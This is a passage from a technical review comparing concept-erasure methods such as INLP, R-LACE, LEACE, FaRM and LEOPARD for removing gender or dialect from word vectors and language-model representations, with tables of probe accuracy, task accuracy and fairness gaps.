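The same comparison shows that a clustering test can miss gender information that remains in the vectors. After INLP, a neural network could still predict gender for 86.3% of the words, even though the V-measure had fallen from 99.9% to 0.31%. FaRM reduced the V-measure to 0.006%. In the R-LACE experiments, where each method deleted one direction, the V-measure dropped sharply after R-LACE but less after INLP or PCA.

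### What else the edits changed

R-LACE and SAL barely changed the scores on word-similarity tests. On SimLex-999, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.399 to 0.392 after R-LACE and to 0.395 after one round of INLP. With SAL it rose from 0.37 to 0.39. SAL also raised the correlation by 0.01 on Mturk771 and on the similarity part of WordSim353, and left it at 0.60 on the relatedness part.

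The nearest neighbours of individual words were similarly stable. Ravfogel and colleagues list the three closest neighbours of 15 random words before and after R-LACE, and 42 of the 45 neighbours are the same. Among the neighbours of "dishes", for example, "meals" replaced "cooking".

FaRM changed the vectors much more than R-LACE did. SimLex-999 fell from 0.374 to 0.242, WordSim353 from 0.695 to 0.503 and Mturk771 from 0.684 to 0.456. Scores fell on all 16 similarity tests that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tried. They note that a nonlinear map can't preserve all distances. An orthogonal projection doesn't either, so this does not explain why FaRM's losses were so much larger than R-LACE's.

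Performance on downstream tasks dropped less than the similarity scores suggest. The F1 score for tagging words with their parts of speech fell from 95.2% to 93.0%, and accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 80.9% to 74.6%. These classifiers were trained on the edited vectors, so they could adapt to the new arrangement, whereas a similarity test compares the vectors directly.

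Rank is misleading here. FaRM has a higher rank than INLP (247 against 210) but a lower alignment score (0.65 against 0.85). On the scale from random to unedited vectors, INLP keeps about 70% of the neighbourhood structure and FaRM about 30%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* raises the same general objection, that nonlinear erasers may damage information unrelated to the concept.

KRaM does look good beside methods that try to solve the problem by estimating mutual information. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained an eraser to keep as much information as possible about the original vectors and as little as possible about gender, using four existing estimators:

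| Method | Gender accuracy, nonlinear probe | Alignment | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| KRaM | 52.6 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| InfoNCE | 64.0 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| MINE | 76.8 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| CLUB | 98.1 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| KNIFE | 50.2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Among the information-based methods that train an estimator, only KNIFE hid gender better than KRaM, but its vectors were close to random. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because they have to train the estimator and the eraser at the same time. Of three other information-based methods, MIFR left gender readable, while CCL and ICVAE removed it but also destroyed much of the other information.

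### What the benchmark can show

The gender labels in the R-LACE and SAL experiments depend only on a word's position along the direction g, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", so the design guarantees an initial linear accuracy of 100%. The same is true of the FaRM and KRaM experiments, which used a slightly different direction, the main principal component of the differences between gendered word pairs. The classes also contain only the top and bottom 5% of the 150,000 words, which excludes borderline words.

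It might seem that deleting g, which defines the labels, would be enough to erase them. Suppose that word vectors followed a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XX}$. Words chosen for their high score $g^\top x$ would also differ from the rest in every coordinate that covaries with that score, so the difference between the class means would be parallel to

$$\Sigma_{XX}\,g,$$

which is generally not parallel to g. After the deletion of g, part of the difference between the means remains, and a linear probe can use it.

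This may be why PCA failed. It used ten word pairs, including "she" and "he", and its ten principal components should cover the differences within all ten pairs, unless the software subtracted the average difference first. If they covered all ten, PCA deleted the direction that defines the labels without making the labels any harder to predict.

Deleting $\Sigma_{XX}g$ instead would leave every remaining coordinate uncorrelated with the score. If the vectors were normally distributed, those coordinates would also be independent of the score, and no probe of any kind could beat 50%. But nonlinear probes scored more than 90% after R-LACE, so the GloVe vectors must be far from normally distributed. Words probably cluster by topic, and a network can learn which clusters lie mostly on one side of the line.

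The nonlinear scores are therefore more informative, because they depend on the structure of the vectors, while the theorem already predicts the linear scores. But they describe only the two extreme groups of words, and the experiments do not test whether a probe could predict the weaker gender leanings of the other 135,000. WEAT partly addresses this, and the associations that remain after R-LACE are a reason for caution.

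The similarity tests are a weak check for damage from small edits. Few of their word pairs involve gender, so they would mostly miss damage among gendered words, where one would expect it. Shao and colleagues found that deleting two directions with SAL changed the inner products between word vectors, apparently those of the gendered words, by an average of 64% of their original standard deviation. Part of the change probably comes from deleting the overall mean, which shifts many inner products together. Even so, it is a large change for an edit that raised the SimLex-999 score by 0.02.

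These results have been independently replicated less often than the number of papers suggests. The KRaM experiments report the same figures for INLP and FaRM that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had already published, so the two sets count as one measurement. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, from a separate group, uses the benchmark to compare its own method, LEOPARD, with FaRM and KRaM. Its version has 21,996 words and treats neutral as a third gender class, so chance accuracy is about one third and the 50% target for the table does not apply to its scores.

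## Experiments on profession and sentiment classifiers

The biographies and the tweets have a main task, unlike the GloVe words, so researchers can measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when they erase gender or dialect from its input. Most of these experiments freeze the encoder and retrain the output layer.

### R-LACE and INLP on the biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues compared R-LACE with INLP on biographies, using vectors from frozen pretrained BERT and from BERT fine-tuned to predict profession. They reduced the vectors to 300 coordinates before editing them. As a baseline, they also trained BERT adversarially to predict profession while hiding gender.

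The table gives accuracy in percent for a new gender probe and for the profession classifier. The last column gives the correlation between each profession's TPR gap and its percentage of women. This correlation is high when the classifier favours whichever gender is more common in a profession.

| Model and edit | Gender | Profession | TPR gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 | 0.813 |
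| + R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| + R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8 | 77.3 | 0.102 | 0.615 |
| + INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 | 0.137 | 0.816 |
| + INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 | 0.604 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.9 | 85.1 | 0.123 | 0.810 |
| + R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6 | 85.1 | 0.117 | 0.794 |
| + INLP, 100 directions | 53.0 | 85.0 | 0.113 | 0.797 |
| Adversarial training, linear adversary | 99.2 | 84.9 | 0.124 | 0.827 |
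| Adversarial training, neural adversary | 99.6 | 84.9 | 0.128 | 0.840 |
| Most common label | 53.5 | 30.0 | – | – |

On frozen BERT representations, R-LACE made the gender probe no better than guessing by removing one direction, and profession accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. INLP had to remove about 100 directions, a third of the space, and profession accuracy fell by 7.2 points. INLP's TPR gap was only 0.01 smaller than R-LACE's.

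The number of deleted dimensions doesn't fully explain INLP's loss, because R-LACE lost only 1.9 points when it also deleted 100 dimensions. Once R-LACE has deleted the direction that separates the class means, any choice of the other 99 gives the same objective value. INLP selects each direction for how well it predicts gender, and in these data such directions probably also help predict profession.

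The two methods differ little on the fine-tuned model. Neither reduced profession accuracy by more than 0.2 points, even after deleting 100 directions. Fine-tuning probably concentrates the information about profession in a few directions, since a linear classifier for 28 professions needs at most 27. The TPR gap fell by at most 0.01, about one standard deviation across the five runs, so the experiment is too noisy to show that either method made the classifier fairer. The gap may persist because the encoder has already mixed gender into its evidence about profession. If the same description produces weaker evidence of nursing when the subject is a man, deleting the gender direction at the last layer won't correct that.

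To train the adversarial models, Ravfogel and colleagues attached a gender classifier to BERT and reversed its gradient, so that training pushed the encoder to make gender harder to predict. That classifier's accuracy always ended below 55%, but new linear probes recovered gender more than 99% of the time, more often than from the ordinary fine-tuned model. The TPR gap didn't shrink either.

The original INLP experiments also included a bag-of-words classifier, which has one weight for each word and profession, so Ravfogel and colleagues could see which words the projection affects. The weights for "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, though the weights for some unrelated words also changed a lot. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%, and the TPR gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124.

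With summed FastText word vectors, INLP reduced the correlation between TPR gaps and the share of women from 0.896 to 0.425. This is lower than the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues reported for similar vectors after removing all names and pronouns from the text.

### SAL and LEACE

Shao and colleagues tested SAL on the biographies with the same two kinds of vectors. Each cell gives profession accuracy followed by the TPR gap:

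| Vectors | No edit | INLP | SAL, 1 direction | SAL, 2 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.75, 0.20 | 0.71, 0.09 | 0.76, 0.18 | 0.76, 0.12 |
| BERT | 0.80, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.06 | 0.78, 0.17 | 0.78, 0.09 |

Removing two directions with SAL removed much of the gap and kept most of the accuracy. INLP removed more of the gap but lost 11 points of accuracy on BERT. Shao and colleagues call this a clear trade-off. Removing only one direction with SAL had a much smaller effect, as expected if that direction was mostly the overall mean of uncentred data.

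*LEACE* reruns the R-LACE experiment on frozen BERT and plots gender accuracy against the mean squared change in the vectors. Only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not.

The rerun also shows how much the TPR gap depends on retraining the output layer:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Edited vectors, before refitting | 77.3% | 0.084 |
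| Edited vectors, after refitting | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The middle row presumably shows the original classifier applied to the edited vectors, though the paper's description is ambiguous. Without refitting, the gap fell by more than half, and its correlation with the share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but restored most of the gap. Men and women in the same profession can still have different vectors after LEACE, and a refitted layer can learn to use those differences if they help predict profession.

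After refitting, LEACE reduced the gap by 20%, compared with 25% for R-LACE with one direction. The similar reductions are unsurprising, since both methods delete one direction to equalise the class means. LEACE's apparent advantage (0.084 against 0.109 for R-LACE) therefore comes at least partly from the classifier rather than the edit.

### FaRM and nonlinear probes

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used a small neural network to predict both gender and profession from the edited biographies. The majority baselines were 53.9% for gender and about 29% for profession.

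| Vectors | Edit | Gender | Profession | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | None | 98.9 | 79.9 | 0.185 |
| FastText | INLP | 67.4 | 76.3 | 0.089 |
| FastText | FaRM | 57.6 | 54.8 | 0.006 |
| BERT | None | 99.6 | 80.9 | 0.171 |
| BERT | INLP | 94.9 | 77.8 | 0.096 |
| BERT | FaRM | 55.6 | 55.8 | 0.079 |

FaRM almost completely prevented the network from predicting gender, but profession accuracy on BERT fell from 80.9% to 55.8%. FaRM did not use the profession labels in this experiment, so its objective did not specify which information to keep. INLP kept far more information about profession, but the network could still predict gender from BERT vectors with 94.9% accuracy.

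Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also tested the version of FaRM that uses main-task labels. On the biographies, its F1 score for profession was 99.9%, the same as ordinary fine-tuned BERT and AdS, an earlier adversarial method. These scores are hard to reconcile with the 85% accuracy in the R-LACE experiments, and they allow almost no TPR gap. A probe's F1 score for gender was 7.4 points above the majority baseline after FaRM, compared with 8.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.1 after AdS, so this version of FaRM barely hid gender.

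FaRM did better on PAN16, a collection of tweets labelled with the author's age and gender, where the main task is to detect mentions. After FaRM removed both concepts at once, probes for the four combinations of age and gender scored at most 0.7 points above the baseline, compared with 9.1 for AdS and 20.7 for fine-tuned BERT. The F1 score on the main task fell from 88.6% to 87.0% or 86.4%, depending on the variant of FaRM.

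### Tweets with a controlled correlation

The tweet experiments vary the share of happy tweets written in African American English, from 0.5 (no correlation with sentiment) to 0.8. Each cell below gives sentiment accuracy and the TPR gap from Shao and colleagues' experiments, which used a test set balanced for both labels.

| Ratio | No edit | INLP | SAL, 1 direction | SAL, 2 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
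| 0.5 | 0.76, 0.14 | 0.76, 0.12 | 0.76, 0.14 | 0.76, 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.75, 0.22 | 0.75, 0.19 | 0.75, 0.22 | 0.75, 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.74, 0.31 | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.74, 0.31 | 0.74, 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.72, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.01 | 0.72, 0.36 | 0.72, 0.18 |

SAL with two directions reduced the gap by more than half at every ratio above 0.5 without reducing accuracy. At a ratio of 0.8, INLP's gap was close to zero only because its classifier was close to guessing.

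Shao and colleagues then repeated the test with dialect labels for only 5,000 tweets, 5% of the sentiment training data, using ten different random subsets. SAL with two directions had about the same gaps as before (0.11, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.17), and its accuracy fell by at most one point. INLP's sentiment accuracy fell to between 0.57 and 0.59 at every ratio.

A likely reason is that a probe with few examples and many coordinates can fit accidental patterns. INLP deletes a direction for each such probe, and many of those directions may have nothing to do with dialect. SAL also estimates its directions imperfectly, but it deletes only two. When SAL deleted one direction, the gap was erratic in this test. At a ratio of 0.5 it rose from 0.14 to 0.41, and Shao and colleagues do not explain why.

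Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi ran the same four ratios with nonlinear classifiers. Each cell lists the result without an edit, then with INLP, then with FaRM:

| Ratio | Sentiment accuracy | Dialect accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.5, 75.1, 74.8 | 87.7, 69.5, 54.2 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 75.5, 73.1, 73.2 | 87.8, 82.2, 69.9 | 0.24, 0.18, 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 74.4, 69.2, 67.3 | 87.3, 80.3, 69.0 | 0.33, 0.16, 0.12 |
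| 0.8 | 71.9, 64.5, 63.5 | 87.4, 69.9, 52.1 | 0.41, 0.16, 0.14 |

FaRM's sentiment accuracy was close to INLP's, and dialect was harder to predict from FaRM's vectors. But at ratios of 0.6 and 0.7, the probe still identified dialect about 70% of the time. FaRM hid dialect best at the lowest and highest ratios, and there is no obvious reason for this pattern.

Kernel SAL gave weaker results, partly because its computing needs limited Shao and colleagues to 15,000 training examples. On the balanced tweets, it reduced the gap from 0.14 to 0.13 with a polynomial kernel and from 0.15 to 0.12 with a Gaussian one. On the biographies, the polynomial kernel reduced the gap from 0.33 to 0.25 without changing accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.68, but the gap grew from 0.23 to 0.31. Shao and colleagues found this unexpected and noted that the Gaussian classifier overfitted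 badly.

### Why a correlated task loses accuracy

Accuracy fell most when the concept and the main task were strongly correlated. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute this to a trade-off that Zhao and Gordon described in 2019. If the two labels are correlated, making a representation fair limits how well anyone can predict the main task from it.

A simple version of the argument comes from counting errors. Suppose that a classifier's predictions are independent of dialect, so it labels the same share q of tweets happy in both dialects. If the true shares are $b_1$ and $b_2$, it must mislabel at least $|b_1-q|$ of the tweets in one dialect and $|b_2-q|$ in the other. The two error rates therefore satisfy

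$$\mathrm{err}_1+\mathrm{err}_2\ \ge\ |b_1-q|+|b_2-q|\ \ge\ |b_1-b_2|.$$

At a ratio of 0.8, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the error rates add up to at least 0.6. Since the dialects are equally common, accuracy can't exceed 70%. The limit is 80% at a ratio of 0.7 and 90% at 0.6. This limit applies to every method, because the argument doesn't depend on the vectors or the classifier.

The same reasoning suggests that FaRM lost more accuracy on the biographies than it had to. For a classifier that is nearly always right, the demographic parity score measures how differently men and women are distributed across professions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report a score of 0.46 for the fine-tuned BERT with the 99.9% F1 score. If they summed the differences over all professions, as their formula specifies, then for a classifier with perfect demographic parity, the error rates for men and women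 must add up to at least half of that, 0.23. This gives an accuracy ceiling of about 88%, far above FaRM's 56%. The estimate is rough because they report very different scores for pretrained BERT in two experiments, 1.68 and 0.43, so they may not have calculated the measure the same way each time.

The ceiling applies only when the test data have the same correlation. On a balanced test set, a classifier that ignored dialect could in principle be perfect. But erasure can still reduce accuracy there, because the direction that it deletes contains part of the main task. Let s be the difference between the average happy and sad vectors within a dialect, and t the difference between the average vectors of the two dialects within a sentiment. If the two effects simply add, the difference between the overall dialect means at ratio r is

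$$t+(2r-1)\,s.$$

At 0.5 this is t alone. At 0.8 it is t + 0.6s, so deleting it also removes part of the sentiment direction s. If s and t are orthogonal and equally long, the deletion removes about a quarter of the squared length of s. SAL's accuracy did not change at 0.8, which suggests that the loss was small for the real vectors, possibly because they contain sentiment in many other directions.

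### Why probe accuracy and the TPR gap diverge

Several results above show that hiding the concept doesn't reliably close the TPR gap. On fine-tuned BERT, R-LACE reduced gender accuracy by more than 40 points but the gap by only 0.006. On the tweets, FaRM's version with a main task almost completely hid dialect from probes, but its gap of 0.14 was the same as ordinary fine-tuned BERT's. In the biography experiments without a main task, FaRM's gap was 0.006 on FastText and 0.079 on BERT, although its gender accuracies on the two differed by only two points.

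One reason is that a concept can have the same mean overall but different means within a main-task class. Suppose each tweet has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a happy tweet and 0 for a sad one, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is 1 for African American English and 0 for Standard American English. Train a logistic regression at a ratio of 0.8, and count how many happy tweets it recognises in each dialect:

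| Edit | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 62% |
| LEACE | 66% | 95% |
| Delete the second coordinate | 84% | 84% |

The unedited classifier uses dialect as evidence of sentiment, which gives a gap of 0.33. LEACE equalises the overall dialect means by making the second coordinate constant, lowering the first by 0.3 for African American English and raising it by 0.3 for Standard American English. A logistic regression can no longer predict dialect, but the gap is now 0.29 in the opposite direction.

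Deleting only the second coordinate closes the TPR gap, but dialect remains predictable because the first coordinate still contains sentiment and happy tweets are more often in African American English. So when the labels are correlated, erasing a concept from the whole dataset is a different goal from erasing it within each main-task class. The TPR gap depends on erasure within each class, which is why the original INLP experiments trained each probe on a single profession or sentiment.

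Real vectors are less extreme than this example. After LEACE, the gaps on the biographies were still positively correlated with the share of women, so the edit did not generally reverse them. A retrained classifier can also combine many weak traces of gender that remain within a profession.

### Why INLP's scores differ between papers

INLP is the common baseline in these experiments, but its scores vary widely. For biographies with pretrained BERT vectors, the four sets of results are:

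| Experiments | Relevant detail | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original INLP | 300 probes, each trained on one profession | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| R-LACE | 100 directions out of 300 | 79.1 → 71.9 | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| SAL | 115,000 biographies instead of 393,423 | 80 → 69 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| FaRM | Neural network predicts profession | 80.9 → 77.8 | 0.171 → 0.096 |

The unedited gaps range from 0.145 to 0.21, so the experiments already differed before INLP. The choice of probe data probably also contributed. A probe trained on all the biographies can use profession to guess gender, and INLP then deletes information about profession. Training on one profession at a time prevents this, but Ravfogel and colleagues do not mention that step when they describe INLP in the R-LACE paper. If they left it out, that would help explain why removing 100 directions reduced accuracy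 more there than using 300 probes did in the original experiments. In the FaRM experiments, the neural network may recover information about profession that a linear classifier would miss.

The tweet results differ partly because of the test data. As the ratio went from 0.5 to 0.8, unedited accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.84 in the original INLP experiments but fell from 0.76 to 0.72 in the SAL experiments. The rise suggests that the original test sets had the same correlation as the training sets, so a classifier could gain accuracy by using dialect. On such data at a ratio of 0.8, no classifier whose predictions were independent of dialect could have scored above 70%, so much of INLP's fall from 0.84 to 0.67 came from no longer using dialect. This does not explain INLP's fall from 0.72 to 0.52 in the SAL experiments, where the test set was balanced.

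In the original INLP experiments at a ratio of 0.8, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap and hardly affected accuracy. After that, both fell faster. Ravfogel and colleagues call their stopping point somewhat arbitrary and suggest that users choose how much accuracy to give up. A single INLP score in a comparison therefore depends on where the experimenters stopped.

### Concepts and encoders in these tests

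These experiments erase one binary concept, either gender or a proxy for dialect, except those on PAN16, which erase age and gender together. A concept with many classes would require more deletions and could reduce accuracy more.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested R-LACE on other binary concepts, but in images rather than text. They shrank photographs of faces to 50 by 50 grey pixels and erased six attributes, including glasses, smiles and beards, directly from the pixel values. For every attribute, deleting one direction brought a linear classifier to within one point of the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. Erasing the glasses attribute made everyone appear to wear dark glasses, so the images no longer showed who had really worn them. Erasing the smile attribute blurred the area around the mouth.

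The text encoders are BERT, FastText and DeepMoji, which date from 2016 to 2018. The theorem about equal class means applies to vectors from any encoder, so removing one direction should also be enough to hide a binary concept from linear probes on newer models. The loss of accuracy and the changes in the TPR gap depend on how each encoder represents the concept and the main task, so those results may not hold for larger models.

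Most of the experiments also retrain the output layer, so their results apply to organisations that can do the same. The LEACE rerun shows how different the gap can be without retraining. The results are even weaker evidence about edits in the middle of a network, where many fixed nonlinear layers still process the edited vectors.

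## Experiments on language models and later comparisons

Experiments that edit vectors partway through a language model can show how much the edit harms computation in the fixed layers that follow, which the experiments on word vectors and biographies could not.

### Erasing part of speech at one layer

In 2021, Elazar and others introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's hidden vectors and measures how much worse the model then predicts words. *LEACE* repeats their experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech as the concept. Each run edits one layer and passes the result through the remaining layers.

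To erase part of speech from BERT, INLP ran for 20 rounds and deleted 360 of 768 dimensions, but a probe could still predict part of speech with better than majority accuracy. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP's result is hard to interpret because deleting nearly half the space removes much more than part of speech.

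*LEACE* concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Another possibility is that later layers can recover the part of speech from nonlinear traces after an early edit, but have almost no opportunity to do so after an edit at layer 11.

### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing addresses this by editing the input of every transformer block, the unit of layers that a language model repeats. It fits the edits in order:

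1. Run the text through the embedding layer to get the input of the first block.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and their part-of-speech labels, and apply the edit.
3. Run the block on the edited vectors to get the input of the next block.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last block, and store every edit.

Fitting all the edits to the unedited model would be simpler, but the later edits would not equalise the class means, because each edit changes the vectors that reach the next block.

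The experiment used seven models from Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families. The edits were fitted on about 4.2 million tokens, labelled by the spaCy software, from text like each family's training data, and prediction was measured on another 4.2 million. The controls were full-rank SAL and deleting the same number of random directions.

The table gives the average number of bits each model needs to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

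| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

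Random deletion barely changed the models' loss, LEACE raised it substantially, and SAL raised it more than LEACE did on every model. Removing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its loss by 2.55 bits per byte with SAL and by 1.04 with LEACE, so using SAL alone would have overstated the effect of the removal.

LEACE's figures probably also overstate the effect of removing part-of-speech information. Every model edited with SAL, and three of the four Pythia models edited with LEACE, did worse than the token-frequency predictor. A model missing only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so part of the loss must come from general disruption.

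The random control doesn't settle how much, because it deletes as many dimensions as the other edits but doesn't change the vectors by the same amount. Class means often differ along directions in which the vectors vary a lot, and deleting such a direction moves the vectors further than deleting a random one. A control that removed the same amount of variance would be more informative.

Small differences between edits matter because each block computes its output from vectors that all the earlier edits have already distorted. As a rough illustration, suppose LEACE preserves 99% of some useful signal at each block and SAL preserves 97%. After the 32 blocks of LLaMA 7B, 72% of the signal would remain with LEACE but only 38% with SAL. Real errors won't multiply this neatly, partly because each block adds its output to a running total. The LLaMA results fit this account, since LEACE's damage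 grew with model size and larger LLaMA models have more blocks. The Pythia results show no such trend.

SAL's extra damage could come from its larger change to the vectors or from its failure to restore their mean. The experiment does not separate the two.

It also leaves out INLP and R-LACE. *LEACE* argues that applying INLP at several layers would reduce the model's output to gibberish. The paper also calls for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, measuring behaviour as well as loss.

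### LEOPARD: matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, the method from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, uses an orthogonal projection like R-LACE and SAL but tries to stop nonlinear probes as well. It chooses the projection by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between classes. For two classes A and B,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E[k(a,a')]+E[k(b,b')]-2E[k(a,b)],$$

where a and a′ are edited vectors drawn from class A, b and b′ are drawn from class B, and k is a kernel. If k is the ordinary inner product, this equals $\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$, so setting it to zero is the same condition as in the LEACE theorem. LEOPARD uses Gaussian kernels instead, for which the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

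LEOPARD writes the projection as $UU^\top$, where U has r columns. The user chooses r, the number of dimensions to keep, so the removed rank is d − r. LEOPARD trains U by gradient descent with a penalty that keeps its columns close to orthonormal. After training, it rounds the result to the nearest projection, as R-LACE does.

Training LEOPARD on the MMD doesn't guarantee equal class means. A cascaded version therefore first applies an orthogonalised form of LEACE, which deletes the directions between the class means, and then trains LEOPARD in the remaining space. The second projection is linear, so the means stay equal and the LEACE theorem still applies. The probes in the published tables are small neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

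The table shows results for BERT vectors of biographies. The target for gender is 53.5%.

| Edit | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD | 250 | 88.2 | 77.4 |
| LEOPARD | 50 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 350 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
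| Cascaded LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

The cascaded version, which adds a LEACE step to LEOPARD, retains about 5 points more profession accuracy than plain LEOPARD when gender accuracy is just under 70%. With 150 dimensions, it hides gender about as well as KRaM does, and its profession accuracy is 14 points higher. FaRM and KRaM both lose more profession accuracy than the cascaded version, despite their higher rank.

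FaRM does better on description length. Encoding the gender labels takes 237 kilobits with FaRM's vectors and 192 with cascaded LEOPARD's at 150 dimensions.

The results on the other two data sets favor different methods. On GloVe vectors, cascaded LEOPARD with 125 dimensions reduced gender accuracy to 51.8% and had an alignment score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for FaRM and 0.62 for KRaM. On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Cascaded LEOPARD with 15 dimensions reduced dialect accuracy only to 57.2% and left sentiment accuracy at 70.2%, probably because these vectors encode dialect nonlinearly, so a linear projection has to delete many dimensions to hide it.

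In the same experiments, applying LEACE before FaRM or KRaM hardly changed erasure, but sentiment accuracy on the tweets fell to 66.9% with FaRM and 65.8% with KRaM.

LEOPARD's developers reimplemented both baselines, FaRM and KRaM. Their versions erase about as well as the originals. On GloVe vectors, FaRM scored 52.7% and KRaM 53.7%, each within about a point of the published figure. The probe is a bigger concern because it may miss weaker traces of gender. It is a scikit-learn network trained for at most 20 iterations at a low learning rate, though it easily recovers gender from unedited vectors.

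### Obliviator and stronger probes

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several nonlinear probes on each edit and reported the most accurate one. Their method, Obliviator, starts from the cross-covariance of X and Z, as SAL does. The sum of its squared singular values measures linear dependence between X and Z. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the same sum after a kernel has mapped both variables into larger spaces. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if X and Z are independent.

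Kernel SAL protects only the nonlinear features it fixed in advance, whereas Obliviator measures dependence on the edited vectors themselves. It trains a series of small networks, and each round has two steps:

1. Train a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while raising the HSIC between its output and the original vectors, the round's input vectors and, if available, the main-task labels.
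2. Among functions of the output that have zero covariance with the concept, find those most closely related to the things to be preserved, and use them as the input of the next round.

For a binary concept, HSIC is a constant multiple of the squared MMD if both use the same kernel on the vectors. LEOPARD and Obliviator are therefore designed to reduce essentially the same quantity. LEOPARD edits the vectors with a single projection, while Obliviator uses a sequence of networks, and the two methods are designed to preserve different things.

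Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with INLP, kernel SAL, FaRM, KRaM and the earlier adversarial method AdS, but not with R-LACE or LEACE. On frozen BERT vectors without main-task labels, Obliviator reduced the best probe's accuracy to about that of always guessing the majority class. The best baseline left this accuracy 8 points higher on the biographies, 9 on tweet sentiment and 12 on tweets labelled for mentions of other users. On fine-tuned BERT, the gaps were 12 to 14 points.

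The 8-point gap on the biographies differs from the LEOPARD results, where KRaM was only 3 points above majority accuracy. Both experiments used BERT's final-layer vectors, so the difference probably comes from the stronger probes, although different KRaM implementations could also contribute.

The experiments also covered biography vectors from three language models:

- **GPT-2.** Obliviator's trade-off between gender and profession accuracy was similar to that on BERT. FaRM and KRaM fell to near chance on profession.
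- **Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.** Obliviator preserved more profession accuracy than on BERT. KRaM improved somewhat but still left gender predictable, while INLP and FaRM did about as well as on BERT.
- **DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.** With profession labels, Obliviator erased gender with only mild losses of profession accuracy.

Akbari and colleagues infer that more capable models separate gender from profession better, so the accuracy lost to erasure reflects what a model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between the two. The DeepSeek result supports the first claim, but the second needs qualifying because the correlation in the data still limits accuracy under demographic parity. For the biographies that limit is roughly 88%, so a classifier with around 80% accuracy before erasure can in principle lose little.

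When Obliviator trains on profession labels, profession accuracy measures how well it preserves the information it was trained to preserve. It does not measure whether the vectors would still be useful for another task.

Unlike concept scrubbing, these experiments edit only the vectors a model has already produced, then pass them to a new classifier. They extend the biography tests to newer encoders but do not measure how erasure affects text generation. The baseline results are also open to question because Akbari and colleagues ran the baselines themselves. A method that works on BERT but fails on GPT-2, whose vectors have the same length, may just need different settings.

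In the tweet experiment that varied the correlation between dialect and sentiment, Obliviator lost more sentiment accuracy as the correlation grew. Dialect and sentiment really are dependent in the skewed sample, so erasing dialect there also removes some information about sentiment. Akbari and colleagues instead attribute the loss to a biased estimate of HSIC.

### A common framework and its limits

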